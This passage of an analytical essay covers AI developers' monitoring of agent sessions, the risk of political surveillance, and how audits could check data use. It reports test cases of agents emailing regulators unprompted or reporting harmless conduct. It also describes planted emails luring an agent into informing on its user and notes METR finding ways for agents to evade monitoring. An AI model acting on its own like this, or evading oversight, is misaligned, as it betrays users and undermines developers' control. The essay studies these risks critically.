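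A lower threshold for reviewing conversations and a high one for referring them to the police might reduce both missed threats and needless referrals. Giansante writes that Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone decided to call the police. These experts would have no commercial interest in the decision, but they would see the conversations of harmless users.

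OpenAI also publishes too little for outsiders to judge its threshold. Its transparency page includes counts of government requests and child safety reports, but not of the referrals it makes to police on its own initiative. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about its policies and its dealings with Van Rootselaar, and The Canadian Press reported in October that the company was challenging the order in court.

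### Agents that report their own users

In tests, some AI agents with access to email have acted on their disapproval, which a chatbot can only express in writing. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the new model's abilities and risks, describes one such test. The model worked as an agent inside a fictional drug company, with instructions to act boldly in the service of its values. When it found evidence that the company had falsified clinical trial data, it emailed US regulators without asking anyone.

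Anthropic explained that this behavior required unusually free access to tools and unusual instructions, so it is weak evidence of what agents do in ordinary use. It did show that a model may treat a general instruction to take initiative as permission to contact the authorities, which the deployer who wrote the instruction might not have intended.

A later test suggests that models would be poor informants. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing models in simulated situations, and used it to check models from several developers for whistleblowing. Some models tried to report conduct that was explicitly harmless, such as a company putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean.

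An agent's report also skips the review that comes before a developer's referral. At OpenAI, trained staff first read the flagged conversation and may look at other activity on the account. An agent has only the material it has come across, which a stranger may have planted. Someone who wanted to harm the user in the insurance example could email her a fake discussion of insurance fraud for her agent to find when it searches her mailbox.

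Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that whistleblowing by an AI could in principle be justified, but tells Claude to "basically rule out" doing it without authorization for now. Its reasons are that Claude's judgment isn't good enough, mistakes would do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. OpenAI's guide to model behavior, the Model Spec, tells agents to stay within a scope agreed with the user, which would presumably exclude an unrequested tip to the police. Both policies seem right for now. But they cover only what the model does on its own initiative, and the developer can still flag the same session through its own monitoring and send it to the police.

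### One more line in the classifier

Suppose a developer uses a language model to screen sessions for a written list of things, such as fraud, malware and biological weapons. Sessions that score highly go to a reviewer, who can open the account's other sessions and refer the case to the police. Officials then pressure the developer into adding "organizing to obstruct government operations" to the list.

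That week a user asks her agent to find a meeting hall, write a leaflet against a new detention center and email it to forty neighbors. The system flags the session only because of the new line, and the reviewer also gets the names of the neighbors, who may share her opinion. A chatbot that only wrote the leaflet would have revealed much less.

The app sends the developer the same data as before, so capturing its network traffic would show no difference, and a privacy policy that already permits monitoring for breaches of the terms may not need new wording. If the developer keeps sessions for 30 days, it can also apply the new line to the past month's sessions and find people who organized before the category existed.

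The system would probably be better at finding dissidents than terrorists. The table uses the hypothetical classifier from the earlier example, with the same error rates and 10 million sessions a day. The political categories are also hypothetical.

| What it looks for | Matching sessions a day | Total flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misuse | 100 | about 10,100 | 0.9% |
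| Organizing against the government | 10,000 | about 19,500 | 49% |
| Criticizing the government | 100,000 | about 104,900 | 91% |

Surveillance with a given error rate produces a far more reliable list of government critics than of people planning mass murder, because critics are much more common. A government that mainly wants to frighten people can also tolerate mistakes in the list.

One reply is that employees would notice. OpenAI's staff argued over a single account in 2025, and some would surely object to reading leaflets. This protection weakens as software takes over the reviewing. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, for example, the company's staff can't read flagged sessions, so the people most likely to complain about a badly drawn category might not notice it. Business customers, who get the full alerts, still might.

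Apple faced this objection in 2021, when it planned to check photos on iPhones, before they were uploaded to iCloud, against a list of known child abuse images. Critics pointed out that a government could try to add political images to the list. Apple promised to refuse, and to use only entries supplied by child safety organizations in at least two countries. It abandoned the plan in 2022.

### China's reporting duties

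China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect in August 2023, already include political categories. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity must act against the user, for example by warning them or suspending the service. It must also keep the relevant records and report to the authorities.

The steps are close to OpenAI's: detect, review, ban and sometimes report. An American company would also prohibit much of what the rules prohibit, such as promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred. But Article 4 goes further and prohibits content that incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity and social stability. A question about independence for Tibet could fall under several of these prohibitions.

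A technical standard published in 2024 tells providers to use keywords or classifiers to check what users type. It also tells them to take measures such as suspending service when someone enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. Separate cybersecurity rules require companies to keep network logs for at least six months, and users generally have to register under their real identity.

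Article 11 also forbids providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or illegally sharing users' data with others. This limits what a company may do for its own profit but offers little protection against the state, because a report that the law requires isn't illegal. There seem to be no public figures on how many people Chinese AI companies have reported, so it is hard to tell how strictly they follow Article 14.

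American developers choose most of the categories they look for and usually don't have to report what they find, so they can refuse an official's request or quietly agree to it.

### Telling a safety category from a political one

A safety category describes an act and the damage it would do, in terms that don't depend on who is in power. "Instructions for making a nerve agent" is a safety category. "Harming the country's image" isn't, and neither is "organizing to obstruct government operations", which sounds like one but covers both blocking an ambulance and holding a sign outside a courthouse.

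A useful check for political bias is to change the politics of a session and keep everything else the same. If the classifier flags a leaflet opposing the detention center, it should give the same score to a leaflet that supports the center and contains the same plan. This check would reveal a biased classifier but not one that is too broad, since a classifier that flagged every protest, left and right, would pass.

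Definitions borrowed from the law can also change without the developer doing anything. In July 2025 the UK banned the protest group Palestine Action as a terrorist organization, after activists damaged military aircraft. Expressing support for it became a crime, and police arrested large numbers of people for holding signs. A classifier with the category "support for banned terrorist groups" would have begun to cover those people when the ban took effect, while a category limited to planning or assisting violence would have stayed the same.

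How broad a category can be also depends on what the developer does with a flag. A fairly broad category may be acceptable if the agent only declines to help and the developer keeps no record. If a person's name goes to the police, the category should be as narrow as the lists of known child abuse images. Matches with known images leave little room for interpretation, and they accounted for 12,614 of the 15,079 child safety reports Anthropic made in the first half of 2026.

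Threats against officials are the hardest case. Any safety system should flag a plan to shoot a minister, but a developer that flags every furious message about a minister will mostly flag critics. OpenAI's standard of a credible and imminent risk helps prevent this, but the company loosened it after Tumbler Ridge. The less a user has to say about a target, means and timing before the standard is met, the more a reviewer has to infer from her anger, and the more easily political views can affect the decision.

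Developers could at least publish the categories of activity their agents report, with the date of each change and whether a government asked for it. Knowing that a developer looks for poisoners, for example, gives a would-be poisoner no useful information. A developer that has to keep a category secret even from outside reviewers probably has a political reason for it.

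## How each kind of monitoring could be audited

An auditor can capture an agent's traffic to see what data it sends, but not what the developer uses that data for. Finding that out requires access to the developer's servers or reliable evidence from them.

### Treating the developer's word as a claim

*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) proposes a way to audit AI built into operating systems, such as Microsoft's Recall, which stores searchable snapshots of a computer's screen. The paper treats the company behind the system as "semi-trusted". It assumes the company isn't deliberately stealing everything, since a company that controls the operating system could also forge the evidence. But it treats the company's default settings, documentation, telemetry and later changes as claims that someone has to check.

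They divide such a system into five control points, which also apply to the insurance session. The first determines which sources the agent may open, such as the user's mailbox. The second determines what the system passes to the model, and a careful agent would leave out her brother's biopsy. The third covers the model and its memory, including whether it saves the fact that she takes insulin. The fourth covers tools, telemetry and any transfer to a remote server. The fifth covers updates, debugging and settings that the company can change later. Grok Build's uploads left people's machines at the fourth point, and xAI stopped them at the fifth.

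Chung and Badhe also grade evidence. A promise in a policy is E1, and a design or configuration that outsiders can inspect is E2. E3 is a record of the system running, or a completed evaluation with a stated scope. E4 adds tests that try to make the system fail and are repeated after the system changes. Most of what AI developers have published about their internal use of customers' data is E1.

Chung and Badhe applied their method to four products from Apple, Google and Microsoft, and none earned the top rating on any of five measures. This result reflects the evidence more than the products, because the top rating requires test results and Chung and Badhe used only documents. Both researchers work for Google, which makes one of the four products.

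The "semi-trusted" assumption suits commercial use better than political use, because a company that is careless about its defaults will usually leave evidence, while one secretly helping a government would have a reason to hide it.

### What each tool can prove

| Tool | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wire capture | What left the machine and where it went | The server can change the program's behavior the next day |
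| Open client code | What the program is able to send | The developer may ship a different version, and its server code stays hidden |
| Planted markers | That data reached a particular place | A missing marker may only mean that the test was weak |
| Staff access logs | Who opened a session, and when | They may omit access by software |
| Keys tied to one purpose | Which programs can decrypt the data | The developer may have another copy |
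| Remote attestation | Which program a server is running | The program may itself be objectionable |
| Outside assessors | Whatever their scope covers | The scope may leave out the important question |
| Regulators' inspections | Internal records that the company must produce | They are rare and cover a limited period |

Wire capture and open code are the easiest tools to use without the developer's help, but they can't show what happens on the developer's servers. Even a correct result can quickly become outdated, as in the Grok Build case, where one server setting ended the uploads without an update.

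An auditor can also use planted markers to test whether a developer trains on sessions from accounts that have opted out. Suppose the auditor writes 1,000 versions of a sentence about an invented clinic, each with a different billing code, then picks one at random and puts it in sessions on many opted-out test accounts. When the next model is released, the auditor measures the probability it assigns to each version. If the model wasn't trained on those sessions, the planted version has only a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

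A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the developer might have trained on the sessions after removing the code, or the model might not have memorized it. The auditor should also plant different codes in accounts that allow training. If only those codes turn up, the opt-out probably works. If neither set turns up, the test wasn't sensitive enough. The auditor also needs access to the model's probabilities, which developers don't always provide, and has to keep the developer from recognizing the test accounts.

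Chung and Badhe describe markers and captured traffic as "lower-bound" evidence, because they reveal only some of what a system does. In their hypothetical test of a meeting assistant, an auditor hides the word "orchid-17" in personal mail that the assistant shouldn't use. Even if the assistant used none of the forbidden material in 48 opportunities, they would call the result inconclusive without more evidence of what the test had covered. The sample is also small. If the trials were independent, an assistant that broke the rule 6% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing all 48.

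Access logs address the narrower problem of employees reading sessions. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they log this access. A developer can make later tampering detectable by including in each entry a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, and regularly giving the latest fingerprint to an outsider. If someone then deleted an old entry, the fingerprints would no longer match. This doesn't help if the system never recorded the access. An auditor could test for that by having staff open 20 test sessions by different routes and checking that all 20 appear in the log.

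### Remote attestation in Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Remote attestation is a cryptographic proof from hardware that a server is running a particular, known program. Apple uses it in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle requests too demanding for its phones and computers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes PCC as extending the security and privacy of its devices into the cloud.

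The best independent account comes from Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, who took apart the software on an iPhone and a Mac. Suppose the user asks her iPhone to summarize an email from her insurer:

1. The phone decides whether it can do the job itself. It can proofread text, but it sends summaries to PCC. Apple doesn't tell her which happened, and she has no setting that keeps everything on the phone.
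2. The phone uses tokens to prove that it may use the service. Apple signs them without seeing their final form, so it shouldn't be able to connect them to her account.
3. Each server supplies a signed fingerprint of its software. The phone checks that the fingerprint appears in a public log of approved releases.
4. The phone encrypts the email for servers that pass this check and sends it through another company's relay. The relay sees her IP address but can't read the email, while the server can read the email but doesn't see her address.
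5. The server decrypts the email, writes the summary and should then delete both.

The last step depends on the server's software, because cryptography can't force a computer to delete data. Apple therefore publishes the programs its servers run and lets researchers run them in a test environment. But it has released only some of the source code, and outsiders can't rebuild the programs from source to check that they match. Outsiders know which program is running but have to work out much of what it does.

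Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's live servers behaved differently from what its published code and documentation describe. The source code includes a check of one token's signature, but the servers still answered after the researchers blanked out the signature. The servers also accepted tokens from a different Mac, although Apple's documentation describes a check that should have prevented this. These checks protect Apple from misuse of its service more than they protect users' data. Still, someone who read only the source code would have been wrong about what the servers did.

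Another finding, which affects privacy more directly, is that an extra value stored with the tokens could let someone link requests from the same device. Apple reduces this risk by giving all the necessary pieces only to the server that processes the request.

Attestation also covers only what the hardware measures. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* describes a flaw, since fixed, that could have let a modified server pass for a clean one, though the researcher demonstrated it only in Apple's test environment. SC Media UK reports that Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp has a different weakness, in which a user's device verifies a legitimate server but an attacker could divert the device's encrypted data to another machine. *Unmitigated Risk*, a blog whose author supports this technology, warns that its "vulnerability record" grows every year.

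Someone also has to vouch for the hardware. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) objected that attestation gave users limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple answered part of this objection in June 2026, when it extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers, using Nvidia and Intel chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises a permanent ledger of the Google hardware involved and, for components that could leak user data, roots of trust from at least two independent vendors. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust, and it planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

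Even perfect attestation would only show which release a server runs. Chung and Badhe point out that this doesn't establish that the server uses data appropriately for the task. If Apple approved a release that scored emails for political opinions, the phone would accept it. But Apple would also have to publish that release, so a researcher might find the scoring code. Researchers have no comparable way to check ordinary AI servers.

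### Keys tied to one purpose

Google's attested analytics system restricts what a company can do with data it has already collected. As *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* explains, a phone encrypts its data and attaches a policy listing the programs that may process it. The phone uploads the data only after confirming that the policy is in a public log. A key service running in secure hardware then releases the decryption key only to those programs. If the marketing department later wanted to run a different program on the data, that program couldn't get the key.

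The service also records whether a program has already used an upload, so nobody can keep rerunning an analysis to extract more information. Wiping that record would also destroy the keys. Google has used the system to learn which topics people record in its Recorder app.

However, the public policy doesn't include the prompt that a language model uses to classify each recording. The operator supplies that prompt when the analysis runs. An outsider can confirm that only totals protected by differential privacy come out, but not whether the prompt was about cooking or about support for a protest movement. An official couldn't identify a protester from the totals, but could learn which region had the most protesters. Google could fix much of this problem by publishing a fingerprint of each prompt and letting an auditor read the prompts.

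*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google extended the design to training models for its Android keyboard. Phones upload encrypted training data with a policy attached that contains the whole training program. Publishing the policy therefore makes the program public, although the operator can still load private settings while the program runs. Under Google's older system, phone owners couldn't verify what happened on the server.

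This is close to what an audit of commercial use needs, because an outsider can connect an upload to the only programs allowed to learn from it. But keyboard models are far smaller than the models behind agents. Apple's expansion suggests that attested hardware can now run large models to answer requests, though neither company has described training a large model this way.

Both Google systems have limits. Someone might learn about the data from how long a program runs or how large an encrypted file is. Outsiders can't verify that Google destroys the keys on time. The keys also protect only the encrypted upload, so if a developer receives a session as ordinary model traffic and keeps a readable copy, it can use that copy however it likes.

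The same approach could strengthen Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which already limit what the developers' staff can read. If OpenAI or Anthropic published the monitoring program and supported attestation, a customer such as a bank could confirm which version was running on its sessions.

### Who has been inside

An assessor with inside access can examine things that no outside test reveals, but only if the assignment includes them. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined PCC, and Apple (2026) published the resulting report. In the firm's opinion, Apple's controls over setting up and verifying the servers were effective from May 2025 through April 2026. The firm expressly gives no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, and it bars most outside readers from relying on the report.

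The FTC's orders, such as the one requiring regular assessments of Vizio, are more relevant to customer data. A 2011 order over Google's Buzz social network requires assessments of Google every two years for 20 years. It covers Google's consumer products generally, so the assessments should include Gemini.

Such assessments can still miss serious problems. In 2017 PricewaterhouseCoopers told the FTC that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively over the previous two years. During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained its users' data.

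Regulators can also ask for information directly. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and xAI, to answer questions about companion chatbots, such as how they use or share personal information from conversations. The order covers customer data, but the companies write the answers themselves. European data protection authorities have stronger powers, including access to a company's premises and equipment. Even so, the Dutch regulator partly relied on Microsoft's own tool to read Windows telemetry.

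Independent evaluators' deepest access to AI developers began in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

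These evaluators mainly study whether the models are dangerous, not what the companies do with customers' data. METR says its new funding will support work on autonomous capabilities, monitoring systems, risk assessments and AI incidents. The list isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't mention customer data. There is no public sign that the other three groups' assignments cover it either.

METR's work shows that such an audit would be possible. In October it published the results of a three-week test of how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. METR found several ways for an agent to escape notice. If OpenAI agreed, people with that kind of access could also check whether flagged customer sessions end up in a training set.

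### Three audits

A single "privacy audit" would probably miss a lot, because each use of the data fails in a different way.

| | Safety monitoring | Commercial use | Political use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the developer look only for what it has announced, and how often is it wrong? | Can an auditor follow a session to every training set or ad that used it? | Who can add a category, and who has received people's data? |
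| What to publish | Categories, changes and error rates | Which accounts and products supply data for training and ads | Officials' requests to change categories, and counts of demands and referrals |
| What to test | Staged attacks and a sample of real flags | Sessions traced forward, training records traced back | Matched political sessions, and a reason for every disclosure |
| Clear failure | A flagged session in a commercial training set | An opted-out session in any training set | A category or disclosure that nobody can explain |
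| Hardest part | Counting missed attacks | Tracing records without names | Gag orders |

**Safety monitoring.** The auditor would first compare the published categories with the instructions the classifier actually uses, then check the error rates. A random sample of 400 flags from the hypothetical classifier in the earlier example would contain about four real cases, enough to show that the great majority of its flags are false.

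Random sampling can't measure missed attacks, though. The same classifier missed only five cases in 10 million sessions, so an auditor would have to read about two million unflagged sessions to find one. Staged attacks work much better. If the auditor hid 200 in the traffic and the classifier caught 190, its true detection rate for attacks of that kind would probably be between 91% and 97%. Real attackers may use methods that the auditor hasn't thought of, so the figure could be too high.

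Finally, the auditor would check which other systems can access the flagged sessions. Anthropic uses some flagged consumer conversations to train its safety models, so an auditor could confirm that they are not sent anywhere else.

**Commercial use.** An auditor should search the developer's training sets for test sessions from accounts that had opted out. She should also pick training records at random and ask for proof that the developer had permission to use each one. If 1% of the records came from people who had refused, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of theirs.

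De-identification protects users if training data leaks, but it makes the backward search harder. If a record can't be traced to a user, nobody can check whether that user had opted out. A developer could solve this by labeling each record before removing the name. The label would show only that training was allowed and under which version of the terms. The auditor would then test whether the system attaches the labels correctly.

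For advertising, the auditor could create pairs of similar accounts, use one account in each pair to discuss fertility treatment, and compare the ads that later appear on both. This resembles the profiling test that Vekaria and colleagues ran on browser assistants. The comparison wouldn't detect commercial uses that don't affect the ads. To find those, the auditor would need a record of which analyses staff requested and why.

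**Political use.** The most important record is the history of the category list. It should show who proposed each change, who approved it and whether an official had asked for it. It should also include official requests that the developer refused. At least one approver should work outside the team that deals with governments. The auditor also needs a list of searches through stored sessions, because someone could search for protesters once without adding a permanent category. The auditor could also use the earlier test of giving a classifier two leaflets with opposite politics.

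The auditor should then work backward from the data that left the company. Each transfer of user data to an authority should match a government request, a child safety report or a documented referral.

Gag orders make some government demands hard to audit. A company that receives a national security letter can generally tell only its lawyers, the people it needs to comply and anyone else the FBI allows. An ordinary auditor wouldn't qualify, so a security-cleared inspector would have to check those demands. For other demands, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its full list on the first of every month, whether or not any new ones had arrived, without revealing anything about the list. When a gag order expired, the developer could disclose the entry and prove that it had been on the list all along. This would catch a company that edited its records later, but not one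 that left a demand off the list from the start.

### Objections to opening the records

Developers can reasonably object that publishing their detection rules, such as the exact wording and threshold of a malware classifier, would help people evade them. Developers can publish only the categories and overall error rates, and show the detailed rules to the auditor. Error rates for particular attack methods should probably stay private until developers have fixed the worst gaps.

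A more serious objection is that auditors create another place from which data can leak. In the example above, an outsider who samples 400 flags reads the sessions of about 396 innocent people. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists precautions such as limiting which transcripts each researcher can see and restricting which programs can run on staff computers. Chung and Badhe add that audit logs are also sensitive and need their own access limits and deletion dates. A log showing that a reviewer opened someone's session under "suspected terrorism" could harm that person even if the session itself had been deleted.

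Auditors should therefore read sessions on the developer's systems and take away only counts and findings. If auditors kept copies, police or private litigants would also have a second place to demand them from. Test accounts and staged attacks can replace some real sessions, but not all, because invented users don't make all the odd requests that cause false alarms.

A small company offering an agent built on someone else's model can't afford to design its own secure servers, as Apple and Google can. It could still publish its categories, keep access logs and let an auditor trace a few hundred records. The full set of checks makes more sense for developers that hold millions of people's sessions.

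A narrow audit can also reassure people about things the auditor didn't examine. A customer who hears that Ernst & Young approved Apple's controls may assume the approval covers what happens to her emails, but the firm examined how Apple sets up its servers. An audit report on an agent's developer should state on its first page whether the auditor examined training, advertising and disclosures to governments, and which of these the developer excluded.
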